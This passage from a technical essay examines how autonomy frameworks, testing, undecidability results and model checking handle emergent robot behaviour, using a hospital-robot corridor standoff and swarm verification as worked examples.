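| Heading | 1.5° | 1.0° | 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.333 |
| Speed along the road | 4.1 km/h | 2.0 km/h | 4.20 | 1.33 | 0.178 |
| Speed across the road | 1.0 km/h | 0.7 km/h | 2.04 | 1.33 | 0.368 |
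| Object detection | 95% | 98% | 2.42 | 2.00 | 0.206 |
| Local path planning | 95% | 99% | 4.80 | 2.00 | 0.104 |

The responsiveness values come from the update rates. Vehicle A updates its first five capabilities 200 times a second against a required 150, and the other two 20 times a second against a required 10. The last column adds up to 1.780, and the degree of autonomy is 49 / 1.780 = 27.5, which agrees with the published score. (At one point Gyagenda and Roth write the reliability as the plain ratio of the two bounds, without squaring it. That would give 18.6, so their own score evidently uses the squares.)

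Vehicle B scores only 23.5 on motorways, although it controls its position far more precisely than vehicle A, to within 0.15 m in both directions. B only just meets the limit for sideways speed, and that term accounts for nearly half of its sum. In built-up areas, where the limits are tighter, A fails on position in both directions and on heading. A therefore gets level 2 overall, despite its better motorway score, while B gets level 4.

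The formula measures consistency, which isn't always the same as success. A detector that finds 2% of objects has the same variance as one that finds 98%, because 0.02 × 0.98 equals 0.98 × 0.02. Taken literally, the formula would give both detectors the same reliability. An engineer would spot the problem at once, but not from the score alone.

### Two cars on a slip road

In an invented case, two copies of vehicle A meet where a slip road joins a motorway. Each car slows to let the other go first, detects that the other has slowed, speeds up, and then slows again. Traffic builds up behind them.

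Meanwhile, each car keeps to its chosen path and speed, within the errors in the table. It detects the other car as reliably as before, plans paths that are valid when it plans them, and updates everything on time. All seven rows stay the same, so the sum is still 1.780 and the score is still 27.5, the same as for a car that merged smoothly.

The score can't change because each term in the sum depends on one capability of one vehicle. Gyagenda and Roth acknowledge this limitation. They assume that capabilities are *orthogonal*, meaning that each works independently of the others, and that all run at the same time. They also assume that errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), that engineers know the requirements of the operating domain, and that the autonomous functions are always available. They concede that these assumptions may be impractical in some applications.

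Gyagenda and Roth's framework includes an *integrity monitor*, which tracks the error bound of each capability while the robot is working. When a bound exceeds its limit, the monitor signals a loss of integrity. They say that this can detect several kinds of fault, including "destructive interference of capabilities".

This is a good answer to some cases of interference. Suppose corrections to vehicle A's heading start to push the car sideways, and the bound on its position across the road grows from 0.30 m to 0.60 m. That exceeds the 0.57 m limit, so the monitor would signal a problem even if nobody had foreseen this conflict. An assessor who measured all seven capabilities while they ran together might also catch the interference, because its effects would already be in the figures.

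The monitor would not detect the standoff on the slip road, where no error exceeds its limit. It could also miss interference that affects only timing, as might happen if object detection and path planning competed for the same processor and slowed each other down. Gyagenda and Roth treat response times as constant, so the integrity check doesn't cover timing, though they plan to drop that assumption. They also acknowledge that the monitor can't deal with a failure of the whole system.

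Another reply is to add a row to the table. Gyagenda and Roth say the framework can be extended to several robots if somebody clearly defines the capability and its requirements. An engineer who has seen the standoff could add an eighth capability, "merge with another vehicle within ten seconds", and require a success rate of 95%. If the cars succeed 98% of the time and only just meet the required response time, the new term is 0.413 and the score becomes 64 / 2.193 = 29.2. If they succeed only 90% of the time, the actual variance exceeds the permitted variance. The reliability of merging is then 0, and the vehicle fails the requirement regardless of its other results.

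So the framework can measure the standoff quite well once somebody has noticed it. The example also shows that scores are comparable only if they come from the same list. Vehicle A's score rises from 27.5 to 29.2 when it passes the new test, although the car has not changed.

### Judging a robot by watching it

In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) starts from how a robot behaves in use. He points out that existing measures rely on knowing a system's goals and capabilities, which someone encountering an unfamiliar machine does not know. He also warns that emergent behaviour at runtime may fall below or exceed the level of autonomy the system was designed for, and considers both undesirable.

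Pittman's proposed measure compares the robot's actions with human ones. It needs a lookup table of human actions, such as turning left, with components such as speed, duration and angle for each. An observer's sensors record what the robot does. The algorithm adds a recorded action to the observed sequence if the table contains it and drops it otherwise. When the observation ends, the algorithm checks that the observed and human sequences contain the same actions and calculates the *edit distance* between them, which is roughly the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. A greater distance means the robot acts less like a person, which he interprets as greater autonomy. A score from 4.0 to 4.9, for instance, corresponds to level 4 on the SAE scale.

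In the corridor example, the longer the robot stays stuck, the more autonomous it appears to be. Suppose the table shows that a person who meets somebody in a narrow corridor backs up once and then goes forward. A robot in a standoff backs up and goes forward three times. Both sequences contain the same two actions, so they can be compared. The robot's sequence has four extra actions, and if each counts as one change, the edit distance is 4 and the robot is at level 4. After only two rounds, it would have been at level 2.

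Pittman accepts that the measure applies only to observations with a recorded human equivalent, so it would leave out behaviour that people never show. If a robot spun on the spot and the table had no entry for spinning, the algorithm would discard the spinning before making any comparison. Pittman also treats the result as a minimum level, because watching a robot can't establish the most it can do.

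Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical proposal and has not tested it. Its main attraction is that it assesses a robot in use, where emergent behaviour happens. But somebody still has to write the table of human actions in advance, and the measure is least informative about a robot that does something new.

### Objections to levels of autonomy

Autonomy frameworks do not reliably make even the distinctions they were designed to make. Gyagenda and Roth report a trial in which Clothier, Williams and Perez applied ten frameworks, including ALFUS, to six unmanned aircraft. Only four frameworks could classify all six, and only one did so unambiguously. Even that one did not distinguish between an aircraft with unsupervised capabilities, one with supervised capabilities and one flown entirely by remote control. An assessor is therefore unlikely to learn from such a framework how two aircraft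 behave together.

According to Pittman's summary, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Johnson, 2013) argues that discrete levels of autonomy are at best meaningless and at worst dangerous.

The US military received similar advice. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the leaders of a task force concluded that the many defence-funded studies of autonomy levels were "not particularly helpful" to designers of autonomous systems. They thought the studies focused too much on the computer and too little on how it works with its operator. They also thought levels give the false impression that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that a vehicle can stay at one level for an entire mission.

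Huang and colleagues noted that a robot's level of autonomy may change from moment to moment. A hospital robot may need no help in wide corridors for most of the night, then need a porter to free it from a standoff at three in the morning. Averaged over the whole night, it would appear to need a little help all the time, which would be wrong about both situations.

The task force wanted designers to decide explicitly which decisions the person makes and which the computer makes. This division could vary between mission phases and between ranks in the chain of command. Its framework doesn't treat emergent behaviour separately either, but a timeline of who did what would at least include the porter's visit, if somebody recorded it. Regulators still need categories, though, however crude.

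The task force also found that troops had used unmanned systems in ways that the engineers had not anticipated and the official requirements did not cover. Its leaders noted this "with admiration" and wanted developers to learn from it. Something unanticipated may therefore be worth keeping, and a framework that recorded only failures would miss it.

### What a framework could add

The easiest improvement would be to state the conditions under which a score is valid. For example, "27.5 on motorways" would become "27.5 on motorways, from tests of one vehicle at a time". A buyer who planned to run twelve hospital robots could then see, before the robots arrived, that nobody had tested more than one at a time. The added detail would not reveal the standoff itself.

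A framework could also include an entry for the whole task as well as for its parts. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set a target for the whole task in a competition called the Subterranean Challenge. In the final, robots had 60 minutes to find objects underground, and a report counted only if it placed the object within 5 m of its true position. Gyagenda and Roth found that the rules set few requirements for individual capabilities, and worried that teams might do anything they could to reach the target, at some risk to the surroundings. But a target for the whole task captures the effects of interactions that nobody has listed. If robots block one another in a tunnel, for example, they will probably find fewer objects.

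The two kinds of entry are most useful together. At the hospital, for example, the average delivery time rose from six minutes to nine when more robots arrived. If every capability still passes its own test, the slower deliveries probably come from something the robots do together or from their surroundings, so an engineer can start looking there.

The most direct addition would be an entry for unlisted behaviour, meaning anything the robot has done that is not in its list of tasks or capabilities. The entry would also have to record how hard people had looked, because "none" after ten hours with one robot in an empty hall is much weaker evidence than "none" after 5,000 hours with twelve robots on busy wards. For the hospital, the entry might read: "Two behaviours in 5,000 robot-hours, with twelve robots on four wards. Robots block a narrow corridor by repeatedly giving way to each other.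 Robots gather by a warm air vent while waiting for jobs." The engineers could then move the corridor blocking to the main list and measure it, for example in minutes of blocked corridor per 1,000 deliveries. They might decide that the gathering at the vent doesn't need measuring.

The score should not include the number of unlisted behaviours. Gyagenda and Roth criticise California's disengagement rate, which counts how often a self-driving car hands over control, because a company can lower it by choosing easy routes, times of day and weather. A count of unlisted behaviours would be even easier to lower, since a manufacturer could stop looking for them, and the manufacturer that looked most carefully would report the most and get the worst score.

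## Whether any list of behaviours can be shown complete

An entry for unlisted behaviour would record what a hospital's engineers have found, but not whether anything is left to find. There is a fairly strong argument that nobody can show that. It has five premises:

1. A framework rates only what it has a category for.
2. Some emergent behaviours have no category when people write the framework.
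3. There is no agreed unit of behaviour, so "all behaviours" has no fixed number.
4. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property.
5. A finite number of tests cannot show that a behaviour never occurs.

If these premises are all true, the list may have gaps, nobody can say how many entries a full list would have, and neither reading the robot's program nor running the robot will show whether the list is complete. The premises aren't equally strong. The fourth rests on a famous theorem, but it probably matters least for a real robot.

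### Behaviours without a category

The first premise is close to true by definition. A measure of the whole task, such as delivery time, does respond to behaviours nobody has listed, and this is the best objection to the premise. But the measure doesn't identify the cause, so the hospital's managers could still blame slower deliveries on the lifts.

A framework could also easily make its list complete by using broad enough categories, such as a catch-all. A list with the two entries "blocks a corridor" and "does anything else" is provably complete, because whatever a robot does falls under one or the other. But the list is nearly useless, because the second entry groups every behaviour that nobody has noticed with the ordinary deliveries, and the hospital needs entries specific enough to act on.

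The second premise has wide support among people who write specifications. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) describes autonomous systems as long-lived and continuously running, and says designers can hardly anticipate in full how they will interact with people and their surroundings. Harel and colleagues give the example of a robot that parks cars. Customers could reasonably ask whether it would detect a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath. The makers must also convince people that the robot will cope with conditions nobody has yet described.

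Engineers can add a category once they discover a behaviour, as the hospital did with the standoff. This is a good reply to the claim that some behaviours are beyond the reach of any framework, but the premise only requires that some behaviours lack a category when somebody signs off the list. Each later addition improves the list but also shows that the previous version was incomplete, and no addition shows that it is the last. Engineers also can't add a behaviour this way until it has happened once, which is tolerable if the robot blocks a corridor but much less so if it crushes someone's hand.

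### How many behaviours is a standoff?

Suppose the hospital's robots have standoffs on three wards. Some clear after a few rounds and others last until a porter arrives. An engineer could count these standoffs as one behaviour, as three if the ward matters, or as six if it also matters whether the robots free themselves. If the original list had nine behaviours and lacked only the standoffs, its coverage of the same robot activity would be nine out of ten (90%) on the first count and nine out of fifteen (60%) on the last.

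Existing lists are no more consistent. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) reproduces 28 "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars from California's PATH project. Merging at high speed and merging at low speed are separate entries, while "Follow Local and State Driving Laws" is a single entry. A score of 27 out of 28 would therefore give equal weight to competencies of very different scope.

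A list of behaviours may also need to distinguish them by what happens inside the robot. Harel and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that drives between two posts slightly further apart than its width. It may have judged the gap correctly, or it may have mistaken one post for something else. An observer sees the same movement either way, but an engineer would want to list the two cases separately, because the vehicle that misread the post may do something different next time.

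A convention can fix what counts as one behaviour. Suppose a robot has four commands (forward, back, turn and stop) and carries out one per second. If a behaviour is any sequence of ten commands, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 behaviours, and a computer can print them all. For two robots acting together there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. This list is complete for ten-second sequences, and it includes standoffs, scattered over many entries in which both robots go forward and back. But printing the list does not identify which entries are standoffs, whereas a porter could recognise one by watching the corridor for a minute.

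Harel and colleagues favour a convention in more human terms, a shared vocabulary of objects, properties and actions for each field. They sensibly want developers to be able to extend it, but a list that is complete in this year's vocabulary may then be incomplete in next year's. Because behaviours have no natural unit, a claim to have listed "all" of them has no definite meaning until somebody states the unit. This doesn't prove that any particular list has gaps.

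### Reading the program

Even if the hospital has settled on its categories, no tool can read a robot's program and identify every behaviour the robot can produce in a way that works for all programs. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

Rice's theorem concerns *semantic* properties, which depend on what a program does, not how it is written. A semantic property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide whether each possible program has it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a program that adds one to any number it receives. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it does even this.

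The proof relies on the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. The standard proof of Rice's theorem, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, can be adapted to a robot as follows:

1. Suppose a tool could tell, for any robot program, whether the robot will ever drive in a circle.
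2. Take any program M with its input, and write a controller that keeps the robot still while it runs M internally. If M finishes, the robot drives in a circle.
3. The robot then drives in a circle if and only if M finishes.
4. The tool could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such tool.

The same construction works for blocking a corridor or any other behaviour that the robot can hold back until M finishes.

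*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. Whether the safe ever opens depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted.

Rice's original theorem is about programs that turn an input into an output, while a robot continually exchanges signals with its surroundings. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to such agents. It assumes that an agent and its environment can both be written as code, and treats their whole history as the output of one computation.

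Rice's theorem also has a version for patterns that arise from local rules. A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that each update according to their neighbours, as in the Game of Life. Its *limit set* is the set of patterns that can still appear however long it has been running. *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) restates the known result that every non-trivial property of the limit set is undecidable, and proves the same for a related set meant to capture typical long-run behaviour. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (2010) shows that, for automata whose cells have only two states, the only exception is whether every arrangement of cells has a possible predecessor. These results require an infinite grid, so they don't apply directly to a fleet of twelve robots.

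Watching a program run can make up for some of this. Pérez-Acle shows that how much it helps depends on the kind of requirement. If a robot must never touch anyone, a single contact proves a violation, but no method can confirm compliance for every compliant program. If every delivery must *eventually* arrive, no general method can confirm either violations or compliance. Two robots that have been reversing for an hour might still get through in the next minute, so the delay doesn't prove a violation.

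If the requirement is instead that the linen arrives within ten minutes, a checker can run the program for ten minutes and see whether it does. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes any such requirement decidable, but also that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, run for almost the whole limit. Ten minutes is short, but each run checks only one starting situation.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from analysing one particular robot, because it only rules out a method that works for all programs, including those written to defeat it. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from adversarial programs and was not typical. A hospital robot doesn't need such a program, for example one that waits for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture before letting the robot move.

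### Real robots have finite memory

A stronger objection is that Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no robot has. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, accept this point for software agents built on language models. They limit the agent's memory, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools. Under these limits, a deterministic agent must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a checker can run it until that happens. Safety is then decidable if a computer can check the definition of danger, but removing any one of the three limits makes it undecidable again.

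Decidable problems can still take far too long. Take a robot with ten sensors that each return an 8-bit number, one of 256 values. The number of joint readings is

256¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

Checking all 2⁸⁰ possible readings for a single moment would take about 38 million years at a billion readings a second. For two successive moments, there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations.

The figure of 38 million years assumes that a verifier visits the states one at a time, and a better method may finish in seconds. Suppose the robot stops its wheels whenever the front distance sensor reads below 50. The other nine sensors make no difference to the result, so *symbolic* methods can treat "front sensor below 50" as one formula. This covers 50 × 2⁷² combinations of sensor readings, about 2.4 × 10²³, in a single step.

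Some problems do resist such shortcuts in the worst case. Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot (2025), in *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds*, study finite networks of parts that update their states according to one another. If we describe a fleet this way, a deadlock is a configuration that leads back to itself, and a livelock such as the corridor standoff is a cycle of configurations. (A fleet parked for the night also leads back to itself, so somebody would have to inspect each result.)

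Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot review results showing that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a configuration that leads back to itself, or a cycle of a given length. Nobody knows a method for either problem that is fast on every network. They also show that any property expressible in a certain broad logical language is hard in this way, provided that infinitely many networks have it and infinitely many don't. Franco and Gershenson's safety problem is PSPACE-complete even when the checker can read the agent's full description, and computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder still. These results describe worst cases, though, and two robots in one corridor may be easy to analyse.

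So useful proofs about real robots are mathematically possible. They are harder to use for completing a list of behaviours, because somebody must first state the property to check. An engineer who asks whether two robots can block a corridor for ever may well get an answer, but even a perfect checker won't report the standoff if nobody thinks to ask about it.

Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking (the automatic exploration of every state of a formal model), sees a further obstacle in *open* systems, whose surroundings nobody controls. A proof needs a model of how the system and its surroundings affect each other. As systems become larger and more open, he writes, the number of potentially critical events explodes, and requirements that involve human behaviour are very hard to write formally. He doubts that anyone could break down the 28 driving competencies into properties that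 a computer can check. He concludes that engineers should give up trying to guarantee trustworthiness at design time, and instead prove what they can beforehand and have the system monitor and correct itself in use. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that some commentators similarly consider proof at design time intractable for complex, highly automated systems.

### Running the robot

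The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart described when passing a test would prove a program correct. Their two conditions apply to the rule testers use to choose test sets. The rule is *reliable* if the program either passes every set the rule permits or fails every one. It is *valid* if, whenever the program is faulty, at least one permitted set exposes a fault. When both conditions hold, passing one permitted set proves the program correct, because a faulty program would fail at least one permitted set and therefore all of them.

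William Howden showed in 1976 that no algorithm can produce, for every program, a finite test set that proves the program correct if it passes. Such a set always exists, because one failing test is enough for a faulty program and any test will do for a correct one. But to choose the right set, testers would already have to know whether the program is faulty, which is what they are trying to find out.

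The best objection is that testers can group cases, but grouping relies on an assumption about the robot that the tests themselves do not establish. If a robot's conduct depended only on whether a corridor has room for two, testing one wide corridor and one narrow one would be enough. Engineers routinely reason this way, and they are usually right. In the hospital, however, the standoff also depends on both robots having the same delays.

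Franco and Gershenson calculate how many observations a tester needs without such an assumption. Their tester can present an agent with any memory contents and see what it does next, but can't read its program. If the agent remembers ten values from 0 to 255, a tester who must be right about every possible agent needs at least 2⁸⁰ + 9 observations, almost exactly the number of joint sensor readings above. The proof uses an agent that passes through every possible state of its full memory before repeating one. If the tester skips a single state, there is a safe agent and a dangerous one that differ only in that state, so the tester can't tell them apart. Nobody would build such an agent on purpose, and a delivery robot almost certainly does the same thing at 117 cm from a wall as at 118 cm. Testing is therefore good evidence, and there are ways to calculate how good, but it doesn't prove that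 a behaviour is absent.

Robots that learn make it harder to justify any grouping. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, an article in The Robot Report, Kolhar (2026) argues that listing test cases stops working for robots that learn by reinforcement (trial and error guided by a reward). He is a staff test automation engineer at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, and writes in a personal capacity. These robots often find solutions that no person could have demonstrated, and he calls their range of behaviour "too large, too dynamic, and too emergent to enumerate exhaustively". He thinks conventional testing still works reasonably well for robots that people steer remotely or that imitate recorded demonstrations. He gives no measurements of when listing test cases stops working, and ends by asking other engineers where they reach that point and what they use instead.

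Testing is still necessary. It can't show that a list of behaviours is complete, but it is one of the main ways people find behaviours to add. Harel and colleagues recall a warning by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that a program of his might contain bugs, because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". They take this to mean that running a system can also give people entirely new insights into what it does.

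### Two weaker goals

Since engineers cannot list every behaviour, they could list only those that matter for safety, which is a much smaller task. They would not need to record, for example, that the robots gather by a warm air vent or how often their left wheels turn.

Somebody has to decide which behaviours matter before knowing what they are. Safety engineers often rank possible failures by multiplying three scores, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, but they can't score a failure that nobody has imagined. Kolhar points out that a failure scored 10, 1 and 1 ranks the same as one scored 1, 1 and 10, although the first may be a catastrophe.

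Sifakis argues that for modern critical systems it is practically impossible to foresee every hazard at design time. He contrasts cars with aircraft, arguing that even at the same degree of automation, a car's surroundings are too open for engineers to predict every dangerous situation. A list limited to dangerous behaviours can therefore have gaps, just as the full list can, and these gaps do the most damage. It would also leave out much that the owner cares about. For example, a safety list might omit the corridor standoff, which hurts nobody directly, until it delayed a patient's medicine.

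The other approach is to prove that a certain kind of harm can't occur, whatever the robot does. Suppose a hospital robot weighs 50 kg with its load, and a mechanical governor keeps it below 0.3 m/s. Its energy of motion can't exceed

½ × 50 × 0.3² = 2.25 joules

which is about the energy of a half-kilogram book that has fallen 46 cm. The result holds for standoffs, for circling and for behaviours that nobody has ever seen, as long as the governor works and nobody overloads the robot.

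Kolhar similarly recommends specifying what learning robots must never do, "regardless of what" they discover. Sifakis divides a system's states into trustworthy, flawed but recoverable, and fatal. He counts the system as correct if it stays out of the fatal states and can always recover from the flawed ones in time. This allows for unexpected behaviour, provided a monitor detects it early enough.

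This second approach seems better where it is available, because it does not require a list of behaviours. However, it protects people only from the harms that somebody has named. The speed limit in the example would not stop a robot from slowly pinning a patient against a wall, which would need a separate limit on force. The approach also does not show that any behaviour has been identified or measured, as an autonomy framework would need to. A proof that no collision can exceed 2.25 joules would not reveal, for example, that two robots could block the corridor all night while staying well below that limit.

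## Proof over a model of the robot

*Model checking*, which automatically searches a formal model for violations of a stated property, can reveal the corridor standoff. Researchers have also used it to look for unwanted behaviour in swarms.

### The corridor as a model

An engineer first has to reduce the corridor to a finite number of states. Suppose each robot is waiting at its own end (W), inside the corridor (I) or through to the other side (T). Two letters then describe both robots, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, from WW at the start to TT at the end. The robots follow three rules:

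- A waiting robot enters if the corridor is empty, and otherwise keeps waiting.
- A robot inside backs out if the other robot is inside too, and otherwise drives through.
- A robot that is through stays through.

At each step, one robot may act alone, or both may act at the same time, each responding to what it detected just before. The table lists every *transition*, or move from one state to the next.

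| State | First robot acts | Second robot acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW | IW | WI | II |
| II | WI | IW | WW |
| IW | TW | IW | TW |
| WI | WI | WT | WT |
| TW | TW | TI | TI |
| WT | IT | WT | IT |
| TI | TI | TT | TT |
| IT | TT | IT | TT |
| TT | TT | TT | TT |

The engineer then writes a property in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. F means "at some point", and G means "always". If a stands for "the first robot is through" and b for "the second robot is through", the requirement that each robot eventually passes is

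F a ∧ F b

where ∧ means "and". The requirement must hold on every possible run.

The checker starts at WW and follows every transition until it finds no new states. Here it reaches all nine states. A run that breaks the requirement must go on for ever without getting both robots through. Since there are only nine states, such a run must revisit one, so the checker can look for loops.

There are several. In one of them, TW → TW → TW, the first robot is through and the second never acts. That describes a robot somebody has switched off, so the engineer excludes it with a *fairness* condition, which requires both robots to keep acting. Only one loop then remains:

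WW → II → WW → II → …

This loop is the *counterexample*, and it corresponds to the standoff. The engineer can now try a repair in which, when both robots are inside, the first stays and only the second backs out. II then leads to IW, and the loop disappears. The checker can confirm that both robots get through on every fair run of the model, which no number of trials in a real corridor could do.

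### Finding only what somebody asked about

Suppose the engineer had asked about giving way instead. With X for "at the next step", the rule that the robots never stay inside together is

G (both inside → X not both inside)

The original robots obey this rule. From II they can move only to WI, IW or WW, each of which has at least one robot outside. The checker visits all nine states, including both states of the standoff, and returns "true". It doesn't report the standoff because the standoff doesn't break the rule.

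An engineer could print the table of nine states and spot the loop by eye, but this is hopeless for a model with millions of states.

Engineers can check broad properties, which can help identify behaviours nobody had listed. For example, the requirement that each robot eventually passes doesn't mention standoffs, but it can expose them, and in a more detailed model it would also expose robots that drive in circles for ever. However, this property only exposes behaviours that stop the robots from finishing. Robots that gather by a warm air vent between jobs still finish their jobs, so finding that behaviour would require a different property and a model that includes the vent.

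### Three robots on a grid

Swarm designers write rules for single robots but want results from the group. *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Alan Winfield and colleagues, 2005) uses temporal logic to specify what both the individual robots and the whole swarm should do. Coppola, Guo and colleagues credit this work, in *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018), with the idea of dividing what a robot can sense and do into separate states and actions to make formal analysis possible.

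Researchers were unsure which notation to use. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2004 survey of formal methods for ANTS, a NASA concept for a spacecraft swarm mission. The survey concluded that none of the methods had everything needed to assure correct behaviour. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher, 2018) describes a comparison of four notations: CSP and WSCCS, which describe interacting processes; X-machines, which are state machines with a memory; and Unity Logic, which is for reasoning about programs. None was sufficient alone, and the comparison favoured a blend.

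Clare Dixon and colleagues then applied model checking to the *alpha algorithm*, a set of rules for keeping a swarm together. According to the slides *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, each robot drives forward and regularly sends a radio message, which only robots within range answer. If a robot loses contact and has fewer than α neighbours left, it turns round. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction. Dixon and colleagues checked whether all the robots would eventually be connected, and found that they might not be.

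Their largest case had three robots on a grid of 8 × 8 cells. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, show why it was hard to go further. Each robot has 64 possible positions, 4 directions and 2 modes of motion, or 512 states. With three robots and a variable for whose turn it is, the model has

512³ × 3 ≈ 403 million

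states. Antuña and colleagues reduced this to 3.1 million by describing the other robots' positions relative to one of the three. Two arrangements that differ only because the whole swarm has shifted or turned then count as one. This raised the largest grid for three robots to 16 × 16, and on a 6 × 6 grid it cut the checking time from almost ten hours to seven minutes. Four robots were still too many for a full check within the limit of five days, though restricting the starting positions did produce a counterexample.

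In one counterexample, on a 5 × 5 grid, all three robots head south for ever with one of them out of range. They can do this only because the grid wraps round, so a robot leaving the bottom edge reappears at the top. Robots in a walled room would have to stop or turn.

Antuña and colleagues also wrote their own model of the same algorithm and got different results. In their version, three robots always reconnect on grids of up to 4 × 4 cells but may fail to on a 5 × 5 grid. They believe this model is closer to what the algorithm's designer intended, but leave open whether either model is wrong. Model checking can't resolve that question, because it takes the model as given.

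The result of a check can also depend on assumptions about timing. Antuña and colleagues list four options: all robots move at once, they take turns in a fixed order, they take turns in a random order, or they move at different times with no guarantee except that each will always move again. They left out the first option because it would let two robots swap cells by passing through each other. Leaving it out is sensible for the alpha algorithm, but it would hide the corridor standoff. If only one hospital robot can act at a time, the first to act enters, the other detects it and waits, and the state II never occurs. Both robots then pass on every fair run, so the checker would report no fault.

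### Swarms of any size

A hospital may add robots to its fleet, and some will break down. Checking fleets of two, three and four robots doesn't prove anything about a fleet of twelve.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) avoids this by modelling a few robots individually and merging the rest into one abstract robot. The abstract robot records which states the merged robots occupy, but not how many are in each. In a corridor model with the places W, I and T, it might record "some waiting, some inside". There are only 2³ − 1 = 7 such combinations, whether the merged group has three robots or three hundred.

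The abstract model allows some runs that no swarm of any size could produce. A property that holds in the model holds for every larger swarm, but a failure may result from these extra runs, so it doesn't prove that any actual swarm would fail.

In a later paper, *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio call a property emergent if there is a number t, the *emergence threshold*, such that the property holds in every swarm of t or more robots. Suppose a property fails for two, three and five robots but holds for four and for every number from six upwards. Six is then a threshold, but four is not, because the property fails for five. Seven and eight are also thresholds, since the definition doesn't ask for the smallest one.

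This fits the common idea that a flock needs enough birds, and it also covers unwanted behaviour. For example, the statement "the robots can block the corridor for ever" is false for one robot but true for two. If it stays true for every larger fleet, its threshold is two robots.

No procedure can check infinitely many swarm sizes one by one, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio's relies on a limit to what a property can distinguish. The *temporal depth* of a formula is the number of temporal operators nested inside one another, so F a has a depth of 1. This formula is true both for a robot that backs out three times before it passes and for one that backs out three hundred times, because both pass eventually. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that two swarms satisfy the same formulas up to a given depth if their runs differ only in how many times they repeat long-running cycles. The procedure uses this result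 to find a size from which either the property or its negation always holds. It gives the right answer for any swarm and property of the kind they define.

That is a strong result, but it covers only one question at a time. It also doesn't distinguish three rounds of backing out, which are a nuisance to the hospital, from three hundred, which might delay a patient's medicine.

Without restrictions, checking a property for every number of components is undecidable, so no procedure can solve all cases. Kouvaros and Lomuscio make it decidable by assuming that the robots are identical, or at least come in a fixed number of types. They also assume that the robots move simultaneously on a finite grid that wraps round, sense only a limited distance, and respond to which actions their neighbours perform but not to how many neighbours perform each one.

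Verification is harder when the robots' behaviour involves chance. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) gives algorithms for checking properties with a time limit. In the hospital, such a property might be that both robots pass within ten minutes with a probability of at least 95%. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, also by Lomuscio and Pirovano, covers properties without a time limit. It notes that the problem is undecidable in general and offers a procedure that works in some cases.

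| Swarm of unknown size | Question | Can a procedure always decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any components | Does the property hold for every size? | No |
| Identical robots, one model for all sizes | Does the property hold for every size? | Not always; a pass is conclusive, a failure is not |
| Identical robots on a finite grid, moving together | Is there a size from which the property holds? | Yes |
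| Robots that act partly by chance | Does a property with a time limit emerge? | Yes, for a restricted set of properties |
| Robots that act partly by chance | Does a property without a time limit hold for every size? | No |

Coppola and colleagues come closest to proving that a list is complete. Their robots must arrange themselves in a chosen pattern without communicating, and they sense only near neighbours. Each robot is programmed with the local views it could have in the finished pattern, and it keeps moving while it has any other view. If a robot has four sensing positions, each empty or occupied, it can have 2⁴ − 1 = 15 different views (excluding the one with no neighbours), however large the swarm is.

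The same local views might also fit together into some other pattern, and the robots would then settle in the wrong arrangement. Coppola and colleagues therefore check that the desired pattern is the only one possible, and that some sequence of moves leads to it from any connected starting position. When the check succeeds, it proves that the swarm can come to rest only in the desired pattern, so a list of resting arrangements with that one entry is complete. The list can be complete because it covers such a narrow category, which excludes what the robots do on the way. Separate proofs show that they never collide or split into groups.

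### What the model leaves out

Schupp and colleagues object that most swarm proofs leave out the robots' physical motion, which may cause unforeseen behaviour. For example, suppose each robot in the corridor model needs 0.3 seconds to detect the other. If they set off 0.2 seconds apart, both end up inside, but if the gap is 0.4 seconds, the second detects the first and waits. The states W, I and T don't include this delay, so the engineer has to decide in advance whether "both act" is possible.

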